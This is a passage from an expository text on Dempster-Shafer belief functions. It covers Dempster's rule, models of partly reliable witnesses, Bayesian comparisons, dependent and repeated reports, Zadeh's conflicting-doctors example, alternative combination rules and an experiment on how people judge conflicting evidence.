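where the sum runs over all pairs of sets B and C whose intersection is A. K is the conflict, the total product for pairs that have no answer in common. Here K is 0.792. Critics of the rule object mainly to what the division by 1 − K does when sources disagree strongly.

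The streets example has only two possible answers, so it does not show how intersecting two reports can narrow the possibilities further than either report does alone. Suppose that a second witness in the murder case, whose reliability is 0.6, says that the murderer wore glasses. John and Mary wear glasses and Peter does not. The first witness, who is sober with probability 0.8, still says that the murderer was a man.

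| | Second witness reliable (0.6) | Second witness unreliable (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| First witness sober (0.8) | {John}: 0.48 | {Peter, John}: 0.32 |
| First witness drunk (0.2) | {John, Mary}: 0.12 | {Peter, John, Mary}: 0.08 |

Neither report supported John individually, but together they give him a belief of 0.48. Peter's plausibility falls from 1 to 0.4. The reports do not conflict, so nothing needs to be rescaled.

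Dempster's rule has a simpler form in terms of commonality. The commonality of A, written q(A), is the sum of the masses of all sets that contain A. Two sets both contain A exactly when their intersection contains A, so the sum over pairs splits into a product:

q(A) = q₁(A) × q₂(A) / (1 − K).

For "slippery", "not slippery" and the whole frame, Fred's commonalities are 1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the thermometer's are 0.01, 1 and 0.01. Multiplying each pair gives 0.01, 0.2 and 0.002. The last product is the unscaled mass on the frame. Subtracting it from the other two gives the unscaled masses on "slippery" and "not slippery", 0.008 and 0.198, as in the table.

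Because the rule multiplies the reports' commonalities, their order doesn't matter. A vacuous belief function changes nothing, since all its commonalities are 1. If two witnesses support the same claim, their uncommitted masses multiply. If each has reliability 0.6, the uncommitted mass is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the claim has a belief of 0.84. Hooper's old rule for concurrent witnesses uses the same calculation.

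### A general model of partly reliable sources

With the product form, one formula can cover many models of testimony. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, give such a formula for yes-or-no questions. They assume that the sources all work in the same way and that the reports are independent given the true answer.

Each report contributes three numbers:

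- x is the mass on "yes" plus the mass on the whole frame.
- y is the mass on "no" plus the mass on the whole frame.
- z is the mass on the whole frame alone.

These are simply the three commonalities. Let X, Y and Z be the products of the x's, the y's and the z's over all the reports, with any prior entered as one more report. Then

Bel(yes) = (X − Z) / (X + Y − Z) and Pl(yes) = X / (X + Y − Z).

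Haenni and Hartmann work out x, y and z for 21 kinds of source. Eleven are complete models, which specify how the source behaves in every circumstance. They range from a yes-man, who says "yes" whatever the truth, to a medical test with known error rates. Seven are incomplete models, such as a test whose error rate is known for healthy patients but not for sick ones. The last three describe a source that is always right when it is reliable and behaves in some other way when it is not.

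The table gives the entries for a "yes" report from five of the 21. Here ρ is reliability, and g is the chance that an unreliable source says "yes".

| Source | Behaviour | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-man | Always says "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Indicator | Says "yes" with probability a if that is true, b if it is false | a | b | ab |
| Occasional liar | Knows the answer and gives it with probability t, otherwise lies | t | 1 − t | 0 |
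| Belief-function witness | Right if reliable; behaviour unknown if not | 1 | 1 − ρ | 1 − ρ |
| Guesser | Right if reliable; says "yes" with probability g if not | ρ + (1 − ρ)g | (1 − ρ)g | (1 − ρ)g |

The guesser's entries illustrate the derivation. When the source reports "yes", there are three cases. If the source is reliable, which has probability ρ, the answer is "yes". If it is unreliable and guesses "yes", which has probability (1 − ρ)g, the report gives no information about the answer. If it is unreliable and guesses "no", that contradicts the report, so the probability of this case goes to the empty set and rescaling removes it.

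Bayesian updating is the special case in which "yes" has a precise prior probability h. The prior enters the formula with x = h, y = 1 − h and z = 0. Because one z is 0, the product Z is also 0, so belief and plausibility are equal. The odds on "yes" are then the prior odds multiplied by x/y for each report, so x/y acts as the report's likelihood ratio. With the indicator's entries, the formula reproduces the simplest Bayesian network for testimony. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain matter and arrows from each node to those that depend directly on it; here, arrows run from the claim to each report. With the guesser's entries, the formula gives the model of Bovens and Hartmann.

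The liar also has a z of 0, so one report from him removes all uncommitted belief even without a prior. If N such sources all say "yes", then either all of them are telling the truth or all of them are lying, and the formula becomes

tᴺ / (tᴺ + (1 − t)ᴺ).

Laplace published this result. When three witnesses who each tell the truth 80% of the time agree, the formula gives a probability of 0.985 that their claim is true. Haenni and Hartmann note that it is controversial whether a formula without a prior yields a proper Bayesian probability. The formula's value matches the Bayesian answer for an even prior. George Boole later gave a version with an explicit prior.

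A practical example is the Miller-Rabin test, which computers use to check whether a number is prime. It always passes a prime, and it passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. After N passes, the belief that the number is prime is at least 1 − (1/4)ᴺ, with no prior needed. But anyone who knows how common primes are among the candidates should use that knowledge. If 1% of the candidates are prime, then after one pass the belief that a number is prime is 0.75, but the probability could be as low as 0.04. After ten passes, both are above 0.999.

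### Two reports against one

Suppose that three sources, each with reliability 0.6, answer a question. Two say "yes" and one says "no". For belief-function witnesses, each "yes" has x = 1, y = 0.4 and z = 0.4, and the "no" has x and y exchanged. The products are

X = 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, Y = 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16 and Z = 0.4³ = 0.064.

The belief in "yes" is therefore 0.336/0.496 = 0.677, and its plausibility is 0.4/0.496 = 0.806.

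The Bayesian calculation here uses an even prior and the assumption that unreliable sources guess "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Each source is then right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The "no" cancels one "yes", which leaves odds of 4 to 1 and a probability of 0.8. This is just inside the range from 0.677 to 0.806, but the probability leaves the range as the number of sources grows.

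| "Yes" and "no" reports | Belief | Plausibility | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.677 | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.701 | 0.749 | 0.800 |
| 11 and 10 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.800 |

The Bayesian probability depends only on the margin of "yes" reports over "no" reports. The same is true of the answer for occasional liars, with or without a prior, and of the answer for belief-function witnesses when there is a precise prior. Without a precise prior, the belief-function result also depends on the number of reports. As reports are added, the uncommitted mass shrinks toward zero, and the range narrows toward 0.714 when the margin is one.

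The margin between "yes" and "no" reports is not enough to determine the probability if unreliable sources favour one answer. If they say "yes" 80% of the time, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 2.9 in favour of "yes", while a "no" has a ratio of 8.5 in favour of "no". With an even prior, two "yes" reports and one "no" then give "yes" a probability of 0.49.

Haenni and Hartmann point out that ten reports for a claim and none against it seems a different situation from 1,010 for and 1,000 against, although several of the models treat the two alike. The intuition is sound, but the difference is in what the reports show about the sources. If 2,010 independent sources were each right 80% of the time, we would expect a split of about 1,608 to 402. An almost even split is strong evidence that the sources are much less reliable than that, or that they are not independent. None of these formulas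 can account for this evidence, because they all take the reliability as given.

### What happens when a prior is added

A listener who thinks slippery streets are unlikely can enter her prior as a second belief function. Let h be her prior probability that the streets are slippery, and let Fred's reliability again be 0.8. Dempster's rule multiplies h by 1 and 1 − h by 0.2, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2 = 5. A Bayesian who assumes that Fred is right half the time when he is careless gets a ratio of 9. With a prior of 0.1, the probability that the streets are slippery is 0.36 under Dempster's rule and 0.50 under the Bayesian's assumption.

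The 5 is the likelihood ratio a Bayesian would use if she thought careless Fred was certain to say "slippery". Dempster's rule removes only the case in which Fred is truthful and the streets are not slippery. A Bayesian also removes the part of the careless cases in which Fred would have said something else. In the murder case, this is the difference between a probability of 0.91 and one of 0.95 that the culprit was a man.

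The difference can be much larger. For the witness of reliability 0.7 who named one of 100 equally likely suspects, the Bayesian probability of guilt was 0.703 and the belief was 0.7. Combining the even prior with the belief function gives the named suspect a weight of 0.01 × 1 and the other 99 a total weight of 0.99 × 0.3, so the probability of guilt is 0.03. The testimonyraises the probability only from 0.01 to 0.03 because the calculation assumes that an unreliable witness was certain to name this suspect.

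Belief functions avoid a judgment about how unreliable sources behave only when there is no prior. Anyone who wants to use a prior must also model how those sources guess. Haenni and Hartmann's guesser does this, and with g = 0.01 for the named suspect, it gives 0.703 again.

With belief functions, the listener can also discount a prior that deserves only partial confidence. If she is 50% confident in her prior of 0.1, half of its mass moves to the whole frame, so before Fred speaks her belief in "slippery" is 0.05 and its plausibility is 0.55. His report raises these to 0.70 and 0.86. With full confidence in the prior, both would be 0.36 after the report, and with no confidence they would be Fred's original 0.8 and 1. Discounting weakens the prior's effect but keeps the hidden assumption about Fred when he is careless.

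### What the rule assumes about independence

Dempster justified his rule by first treating the sources as independent and then conditioning on the fact that they cannot contradict each other. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, objects to this order. A listener who has heard both Fred and the thermometer already knows that they cannot both be right, so she should not regard their states as independent. It is therefore unclear why she may begin by multiplying the probabilities of those states.

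Shafer's coded messages provide one answer. If two people draw their codes independently before anyone decodes the messages, the chances multiply at first, and contradictions appear only when the recipient tries the codes. Wilson accepts that this justifies the two steps, but doubts that people can often tell whether their evidence resembles such a draw. When the comparison is vague, it is even harder to tell whether the imagined codes would be independent.

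Wilson therefore derives the rule from four assumptions about what combination should do. Two of them, which are hard to dispute, give probability zero to impossible combinations and to combinations that include a state which already had probability zero. The derivation depends mainly on the other two.

The listener gets the same result whether she rules out one state of a source before or after combining the reports. Suppose she learns that the thermometer is broken. If she removes the "working" cases from the combined table, the odds that Fred is truthful rather than careless are 0.008 to 0.002, or 4 to 1. If she makes the correction first, the thermometer reading provides no evidence, and the probability that Fred is truthful stays at 80%, which is also 4 to 1.

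The other assumption is that when a source has two possible states, facts that are certain and contradict neither state don't change the chances of either. Suppose the listener goes outside and finds that the streets are slippery. Fred could have been either truthful or careless, so the chance that he was truthful stays at 0.8. A Bayesian who thinks that careless Fred is right half the time would raise it to 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, because a careless Fred might have been wrong. She would leave it at 0.8 only if careless Fred had been certain to say "slippery", which is the same condition that produced the likelihood ratio of 5.

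Wilson proves that Dempster's rule is the only rule that satisfies all four assumptions. He calls the two substantive ones fairly reasonable, but says the first is strong and that he does not know when it should hold. A Bayesian has a definite reason to reject the second whenever she knows something about how an unreliable source behaves.

Shafer gives a case where the assumptions fail. Suppose that Fred has regular access to the thermometer and would probably know if it were broken. From experience, the listener puts the chance that he is careless in what he says at 90% if the thermometer is broken. Overall he is still truthful 80% of the time, and the thermometer still has a 99% chance of working.

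| Fred | Thermometer | Chance at first | Chance after rescaling | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Working | 0.799 | 0 | Impossible |
| Truthful | Broken | 0.001 | 0.005 | Slippery |
| Careless | Working | 0.191 | 0.950 | Not slippery |
| Careless | Broken | 0.009 | 0.045 | Nothing |

The belief in "not slippery" remains 0.95, but the belief in "slippery" drops from 0.04 to 0.005, because Fred can be truthful only if the thermometer is broken, and that is when he is least likely to be truthful. If the listener now learns that the thermometer is broken, the odds that Fred is truthful are 1 to 9. Revising the thermometer's reliability first and then applying Dempster's rule would have given odds of 4 to 1.

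Belief functions can therefore handle dependent sources, but the listener needs a joint probability for the sources' states. She cannot work that out from the two separate belief functions, which are the same in both of Shafer's tables.

### Reports with a shared origin

The most common kind of dependence is repetition. If a listener hears the same report of reliability 0.6 twice and treats the repetition as a report from a new witness, Dempster's rule raises her belief from 0.6 to 0.84. The same mistake inflates the result of Bayesian updating. With an even prior and a witness who guesses at random between two answers when unreliable, applying the likelihood ratio of 4 a second time raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.94.

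*Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (D'Ambrosio, 2013) tests a computer program on an example by Max Henrion based on the Chernobyl accident. A listener hears on the radio that the release of radioactive material may have killed several thousand people. Other stations and the newspapers carry similar reports, and she grows more confident. Days later she learns that all the reports relied on one wire-service story, which relied on one unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow.

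D'Ambrosio's program assigns the claim a degree of belief of 0.7 after the first report. When a second report arrives, the program treats the two as independent and raises the value to 0.91. It also records the independence assumption, so that it can withdraw the assumption without rebuilding the whole model. When the two reports are found to share a source, the program returns the value to 0.7.

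Such repetition is widespread. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since their sample lacked many of the originals. Their detector also missed every copy that a language model had reworded, so a reader often cannot tell from the text that two reports share an origin.

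If she does know that the newspapers relied on the same wire story, she can represent this in a Bayesian network. She draws an arrow from the claim to the wire story and arrows from the story to each newspaper, with none directly from the claim to the newspapers. Once she knows what the story says, she learns nothing more about the claim from the newspapers.

Suppose that the wire story is right with probability 0.8 and that each newspaper garbles it, turning "yes" into "no" or the reverse, with probability 0.1. With an even prior, the claim has a probability of 0.74 after one newspaper reports "yes", 0.793 after two and 0.799 after three. More newspapers can establish what the wire story said, but they cannot raise the probability above 0.8. If the listener treated the newspapers as independent, she would assign the claim a probability of 0.96 after three "yes" reports.

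The belief-function version has the same structure. Suppose the wire story has reliability 0.6 and each newspaper copies it carefully with probability 0.9. Two newspapers support the claim if the story is reliable and at least one of them copied it carefully, so the belief is 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594. Dempster's rule would instead combine a belief of 0.54 from each newspaper to get 0.79.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives a formula for two arguments that share an uncertain premise. If the arguments hold with probabilities c₁ and c₂ and the shared premise holds with probability s, at least one argument holds with probability c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂/s. With c₁ = c₂ = 0.54 and s = 0.6, this gives the same 0.594. The formula works because it accounts for which premise the arguments share, which can't be determined from c₁ and c₂ alone.

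Two reporters who interview the same official may each make their own mistakes, so reports from one source are not always copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much evidence such reports provide. They assume each report is right 65% of the time and vary the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source.

| Correlation | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability of the claim with an even prior |
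|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

The common advice to count each source once is exactly right only in the last row. In the other rows it discards evidence, including two of the three reports in the first row.

### The cautious rule

A listener often suspects that reports overlap but cannot say how. If two reports of reliability 0.6 support the same claim, the chance that at least one source is reliable could then be anything from 0.6 to 1. It is 0.6 if each source is reliable exactly when the other is, and 1 if one is reliable whenever the other is not.

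Smets describes a case with three independent witnesses and two go-betweens. One go-between has heard the first and second witnesses, and the other has heard the second and third. You hear only the go-betweens, and you know that they share some evidence but not which evidence. If you apply Dempster's rule to their reports, you count the second witness twice. Smets proposes considering every belief function that could result from adding evidence to each go-between's opinion, and choosing the one that commits you to the least.

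Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, turned this idea, which he credits to Smets, into a usable rule called the cautious rule. He breaks each belief function into simple support functions, one for each set of answers it supports. Each has a weight, which is the mass it leaves on the whole frame. A report of reliability 0.6 has a weight of 0.4, and a set without support has a weight of 1. Dempster's rule multiplies the two weights for a set, whereas the cautious rule keeps the smaller one. Combining a report of reliability 0.6 with itself therefore gives 0.6 again. As with Dempster's rule, the order of combination does not matter.

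*Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) sorts four combination rules by whether the sources are distinct and whether all of them or perhaps only one is reliable. The cautious rule is the one for sources that are all reliable but may overlap.

The cautious rule can understate the combined belief. Suppose that the three witnesses in Smets's example each have reliability 0.6 and all say "yes". Each go-between reports a belief of 0.84, with a weight of 0.16. The correct combined belief is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. Dempster's rule gives 0.974, too high, and the cautious rule gives 0.84, too low. The cautious rule correctly counts the second witness once, but it also treats the first and third as if they might be the same person. In the case of two "yes" reports against one "no", it counts the two that agree as one and gives each side a belief of 0.375.

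The cautious rule can also miss an overlap between reports, because it compares weights only for identical sets of answers. Suppose a witness of reliability 0.8 says that the murderer was John, and two newspapers carry the story. One prints the name and the other prints only that the murderer was a man. The articles support different sets, {John} and {Peter, John}, so the cautious rule combines them as Dempster's rule would. The belief that the murderer was a man comes to 0.96, although both articles rely on a single witness of reliability 0.8.

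Denœux acknowledges other limits of the cautious rule. Some belief functions do not break down into ordinary simple support functions, and for these the rule can commit the listener to more than Dempster's rule does. The cautious rule also requires some mass on the whole frame, so a listener can use it with a precise prior only after discounting that prior.

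## Reports that contradict each other

When Fred and the thermometer contradicted each other, Dempster's rule largely favoured the thermometer, the more reliable of the two. The rule gives a much stranger answer when the listener treats both sources as infallible. The best-known example comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic. He criticised the rule in a 1979 memorandum and discussed it again in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986).

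Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. Doctor 1 gives meningitis a mass of 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Doctor 2 gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Only the tumour has mass from both doctors, and the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other products add up to 0.9999 and all fall on the empty set. Rescaling divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which gives the tumour a mass of 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

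Dezert and Smarandache point out in *DSmT*, a survey of their own rival theory, that the tumour gets a belief of 1 whatever positive masses the doctors give it.

### Two zeros

As Cohen notes, Bayesian updating gives the same answer if we read each doctor's masses as likelihoods. Doctor 1's findings are then impossible if the patient has concussion, and doctor 2's if he has meningitis, so a tumour is certain under any prior that does not rule it out.

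Shafer replied to Zadeh that this conclusion is correct if both doctors are perfectly reliable. Between them they have ruled out meningitis and concussion, which leaves only the tumour. The zeros therefore matter much more than the 0.99s. If each doctor had given 0.98 to the favoured diagnosis and 0.01 to each of the other two, Dempster's rule would give meningitis and concussion 0.497 each and the tumour only 0.005.

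A Bayesian would accept those last figures only if the doctors had started with equal prior probabilities for the three conditions. *Why Dempster’s Fusion Rule is not a Generalization of Bayes Fusion Rule* makes this point for any sources that report ordinary probabilities. Suppose tumours account for 1% of such cases and the other two conditions for 49.5% each, and both doctors have already taken this into account. Their 0.01 for the tumour just repeats the base rate, while doctor 1 has found strong evidence against concussion and doctor 2 has found strong evidence against meningitis. A Bayesian divides each product by the shared prior, so that the prior is counted only once, and gets a probability of 0.20 for the tumour.

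### Discounting

Doctors make mistakes, so Shafer proposed discounting their reports before combining them. If a source has reliability r, the listener multiplies each of its masses by r and adds 1 − r to the mass on the whole frame. With a reliability of 0.9, doctor 1's masses become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 for the whole frame. The table shows the combined masses when both doctors are equally reliable.

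| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 0.8 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.009 | 0.111 |

Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that each doctor is unreliable lowers the belief in a tumour to about a third. If each doctor's reliability is 0.9, the belief falls to about the level the doctors gave it. The contradiction also lowers the probability that both doctors are reliable from 0.81 to 0.0004, and the probability that each one is reliable from 0.9 to 0.47.

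A Bayesian can do much the same by adding a reliability variable for each doctor. Suppose she has an even prior and spreads an unreliable doctor's opinion evenly over the three conditions. The likelihood of doctor 1's report is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.924 for meningitis, 0.042 for a tumour and 0.033 for concussion. Doctor 2's likelihoods are the same with meningitis and concussion swapped. Multiplying the two doctors' likelihoods for each condition and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives about 0.486 for meningitis, 0.486 for concussion and 0.028 for a tumour. Each probability lies between the belief and the plausibility that the discounted reports give for that condition.

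Cohen discounted one doctor by 1% and the other by 2%, which gave the more trusted doctor's diagnosis a belief of 0.656 and the other's 0.325. He still found it disturbing that such a small difference in the discounts mattered so much. But if one instrument fails 1% of the time and another 2%, and exactly one of them has failed, the odds are about 2 to 1 that it was the second. The Bayesian calculation gives almost the same figures, 0.65 and 0.32.

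Cohen's complaint that the listener must judge reliability before hearing the reports is harder to answer. In response to the contradiction, he tried discounts of 29% and 30%, which gave a more even result of about 0.42 to 0.40. Shafer's theory allows these larger discounts only if the listener would have chosen them in advance.

### Other places to put the conflict

Other researchers kept the multiplication step and changed what happens to the conflict. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes eight methods of combination, including Dempster's rule and discounting. The table applies some of the main rules to Zadeh's doctors without discounting. The last rule is Dezert and Smarandache's proportional conflict redistribution (PCR).

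| Rule | Where the conflict goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Removed by rescaling | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | Empty set | Empty set 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Yager | Whole frame | Whole frame 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Dubois and Prade | Union of the two conflicting sets | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |
| PCR | Back to the two conflicting sets, in proportion to their masses | Meningitis 0.4999, concussion 0.4999, tumour 0.0003 |

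Smets takes mass on the empty set as a sign that something is wrong, perhaps that the true answer is missing from the frame. His rule gives the same result whatever order the reports are combined in, and Pichon and Denœux (2010) note in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* that it has formal justifications which many of its competitors lack. However, if the doctors have to choose a treatment, Smets's model rescales the masses to get betting probabilities, and the tumour is certain again.

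Mass on the empty set can also never leave it. In an example from Dezert and Smarandache, three sources each rule out a different one of three answers. Smets's rule puts 0.72 on the empty set after two reports and all the mass there after three, so later reports cannot change the result. Dempster's rule also fails here, because it makes one answer certain after two reports and then requires dividing zero by zero.

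Yager's rule treats conflict as ignorance. It avoids false certainty about the tumour, but it also loses the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely, since it gives the tumour a plausibility of 1. Dubois and Prade assume that when two sources conflict, at least one of them is right. Under their rule the tumour has a plausibility of only 0.02, while meningitis and concussion have 0.99 each. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, gets the same masses by giving each doctor a separate list of possible diagnoses and assuming that one of them is right.

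Neither rule is associative, so the order of the reports matters. Suppose doctor 3 agrees exactly with doctor 1. Under Yager's rule, if doctors 1 and 2 are combined first, their reports nearly cancel out, and adding doctor 3 then raises the belief in meningitis to 0.99. Combining doctors 1 and 3 first and then adding doctor 2 gives a belief of 0. With the rule of Dubois and Prade, the two orders give 0.98 and 0.

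Keeping the original products and moving the conflict only after the last report avoids this problem. Even then, if all three doctors have a reliability of 0.9, Yager's rule gives meningitis a belief of only 0.10 and leaves 0.89 on the whole frame, although two of the three agree. Dempster's rule with the same discounts gives meningitis 0.905, whatever the order of the reports. That seems the better answer if the doctors are independent.

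### Whether the rule is at fault

Rolf Haenni, whose work with Hartmann supplied the general formula for partly reliable sources, questioned the need for alternative combination rules in *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives?* (2002). In a 2005 conference paper, he blamed the surprising result on Zadeh's model of the problem. He suggested either allowing combinations of diseases in the frame, since a patient can have more than one, or discounting both doctors by 20%.

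Dezert and Smarandache replied that mutually exclusive answers are easy to find, such as the three remainders when a number is divided by 3. They also asked why the discount should be 20% and not 15% or 22%. The choice hardly matters in this example, because raising the discount from 15% to 22% lowers the belief in each leading diagnosis only from 0.455 to 0.434.

They also objected that conflict does not prove unreliability. One professor may call a student very good and another may call the same student very bad, and both may be right if one is judging mathematics and the other English. But these professors are answering different questions, so their reports belong on different frames and do not conflict.

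A better argument for the critics is that the user may not know when to be suspicious. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects the idea that discounting in advance can solve every problem, and says that no theory lets the user know beforehand whether to trust the result. An example in Tchamova and Dezert's *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2012) shows how easily a problem can go unnoticed. Doctor 1 gives 0.6 to meningitis and 0.4 to "meningitis or concussion". Doctor 2 gives 0.8 to a tumour, 0.1 to "meningitis or concussion" and 0.1 to the whole frame. Dempster's rule returns exactly doctor 1's masses, so doctor 2's report has no effect on the result.

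Tchamova and Dezert call this dictatorial power. It can occur even when the conflict is small, so a warning based on K alone would miss it. It occurs here because doctor 1 again ruled out a tumour absolutely, by assigning no mass to any set that includes one. If the listener gives doctor 1 a reliability of 0.9, the belief in a tumour rises from 0 to 0.29.

Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tried to settle the dispute by designing an electronic circuit. It had three lights, one for each diagnosis, and used currents to represent the masses, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. One half of the circuit sent 32.5 milliamps through the meningitis light and 3.6 through the tumour light. The other half sent the same currents through the concussion and tumour lights. When both halves were on in a circuit simulator, the meningitis and concussion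 lights each received about 0.45 of the current and the tumour light about 0.10. The three researchers concluded that nature does not follow Dempster's rule.

The circuit shows only that currents add. Adding two sets of masses and rescaling the total to 1 gives their average. Averaging is reasonable if the masses are shares of two equally large groups of patients. It works poorly for independent witnesses, because if each witness alone justifies a belief of 0.6, averaging would give only 0.6 for both together.

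Zadeh concluded instead that some reports should not be combined at all. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (1986) imagine a table with a row for each individual and a column for each source, where the mass a source gives a set is the proportion of rows in which that set appears in its column. They allow two sources to be combined only if there is some such table in which their sets overlap in every row. The doctors fail this test because, in a table of 100 patients, doctor 1's column would have "meningitis" in 99 rows, and no entry in doctor 2's column is compatible with it.

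Fred and the thermometer also fail the test. Fred would have to establish that the streets are slippery on 80 mornings out of 100, and the thermometer that they are not slippery on 99. The test excludes any two contradictory witnesses whose reliabilities add up to more than 1, which is too strict for testimony because a listener often needs to know which of two fairly good sources is more likely to have failed.

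Wang (1994), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, objects to how the rule handles long runs of mixed evidence. Suppose that 60% of a series of independent test results favour a hypothesis and 40% count against it, and that each result alone would justify a belief of 0.1 in the side it favours. After ten results, the hypothesis has a belief of 0.37 and a plausibility of 0.78. After a hundred, both are about 0.89, and after a thousand they are practically 1. Wang proves that as such a run grows, belief in the hypothesis tends to 0, 0.5 or 1 rather than to the observed frequency of 0.6. But Shafer says in his 1976 book that someone who knows the chance of a hypothesis should adopt that chance as her degree of belief, so Wang concludes that the theory is inconsistent.

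This objection is weak when the results are evidence about one fixed fact. A Bayesian who receives a thousand independent test results, each slightly informative about whether a patient has a disease, can also become nearly certain, even if 40% of them point the other way. The objection is valid against using Dempster's rule on this frame to estimate a frequency, which requires a frame that lists the possible frequencies. Shafer proposed such frames, but Wang finds them impractical because someone must decide in advance which frequencies are possible.

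### Measuring disagreement

K is also a crude measure of how far two sources disagree. If two doctors each give a third of their mass to meningitis, a third to concussion and a third to a tumour, their opinions are identical, but K is 2/3. This is because K measures only the mass on incompatible sets, not how similar the two belief functions are as a whole.

*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces K with a measure that also accounts for the size and overlap of the focal sets. The method leans towards Dubois and Prade's rule when disagreement is high and towards a weighted consensus when it is low. The weights come from each source's track record in similar cases, including whether it moved past decisions towards the truth or away from it.

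Tests of the method used 16 datasets, with decision trees (simple classification programs) as the sources. On average, the method outperformed eight other belief-function methods and three widely used machine-learning methods. Removing the track records reduced its performance more than removing any other component. This supports Cohen's view that reliability needs continual checking, though the method doesn't help with two doctors whose past diagnoses nobody has recorded.

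Sources that rank the possible answers can also disagree about the order. For example, two doctors might name the same two diseases but rank them in opposite order. *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) classifies the conflict as weak if the sources differ only in the answers they include or only in the order, and as strong if they differ in both throughout.

### How people respond to conflicting evidence

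*The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* (Curley, 2007) tested whether people react to conflict more as Dempster's rule does or more as Yager's does. Suppose one item of evidence gives suspect D a mass of 0.7 and another gives suspect G 0.4, with the rest of each item's mass on the whole frame. Combining them puts 0.28 in conflict and leaves 0.18 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which raises the mass on the frame to 0.25, still less than the 0.3 and 0.6 that the items left there separately. Yager's rule adds the conflict to the 0.18, which gives 0.46.

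The participants were 66 graduate students at the University of Minnesota, none of them in law. They read about a murder with seven suspects and learned to divide their belief among sets of suspects, but Curley taught them no rule for combining evidence. Each student judged 18 single items, then 4 pairs and 17 sets of three. A blood-type match moved an average of 0.83 of their belief to the suspects it implicated. A missing baseball, which pointed to suspects who were baseball fans, moved only 0.21.

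Curley collected 524 judgments of conflicting evidence from students, who left an average of 0.27 of their belief on the whole frame. Dempster's rule, applied to the students' own judgments of the single items, predicted 0.25, and Yager's rule predicted 0.44. Of the 524 judgments, 297 were closer to Dempster's prediction, 121 were closer to Yager's, and the rest were equally far from both.

The judgments behind these averages varied widely, and about two-thirds were more extreme than either rule predicted. Only 25 of the 66 students responded consistently enough to classify. Of these, 17 kept supporting the implicated suspects despite the conflict, roughly as Dempster's rule does, while 8 withdrew support and left an average of 0.56 uncommitted. Because the murder was fictional and had no correct answer, the experiment cannot show which response leads to better verdicts.

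Averaging poorly described how people combine even evidence that agrees. Of the 33 students who judged one, two and then three items against the same suspect, 22 left less belief uncommitted at each step. Only one responded consistently as averaging predicts.

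## Focal sets and the cost of computing with them

Curley's students divided their belief among sets drawn from seven suspects, which allows 127 non-empty sets, but they never had to judge more than three items of evidence together. A program that applies Dempster's rule to dozens of reports has to do much more computation. The amount depends mainly on the number of focal sets (the sets with a mass above zero), and one new report can double that number.

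### How focal sets multiply

In the murder case, the first witness's report that the culprit was a man produced two focal sets, {Peter, John} and the whole frame. The second witness's report of glasses raised the number to four. Suppose a barman with a reliability of 0.5 says John was in his bar at the time, which supports {Peter, Mary}. Each of the four sets stays as it is if the barman is unreliable and loses John if he is reliable.

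| Set before the barman speaks | Mass | Barman unreliable (0.5) | Barman reliable (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {John} | 0.48 | {John}: 0.24 | Empty set: 0.24 |
| {Peter, John} | 0.32 | {Peter, John}: 0.16 | {Peter}: 0.16 |
| {John, Mary} | 0.12 | {John, Mary}: 0.06 | {Mary}: 0.06 |
| {Peter, John, Mary} | 0.08 | {Peter, John, Mary}: 0.04 | {Peter, Mary}: 0.04 |

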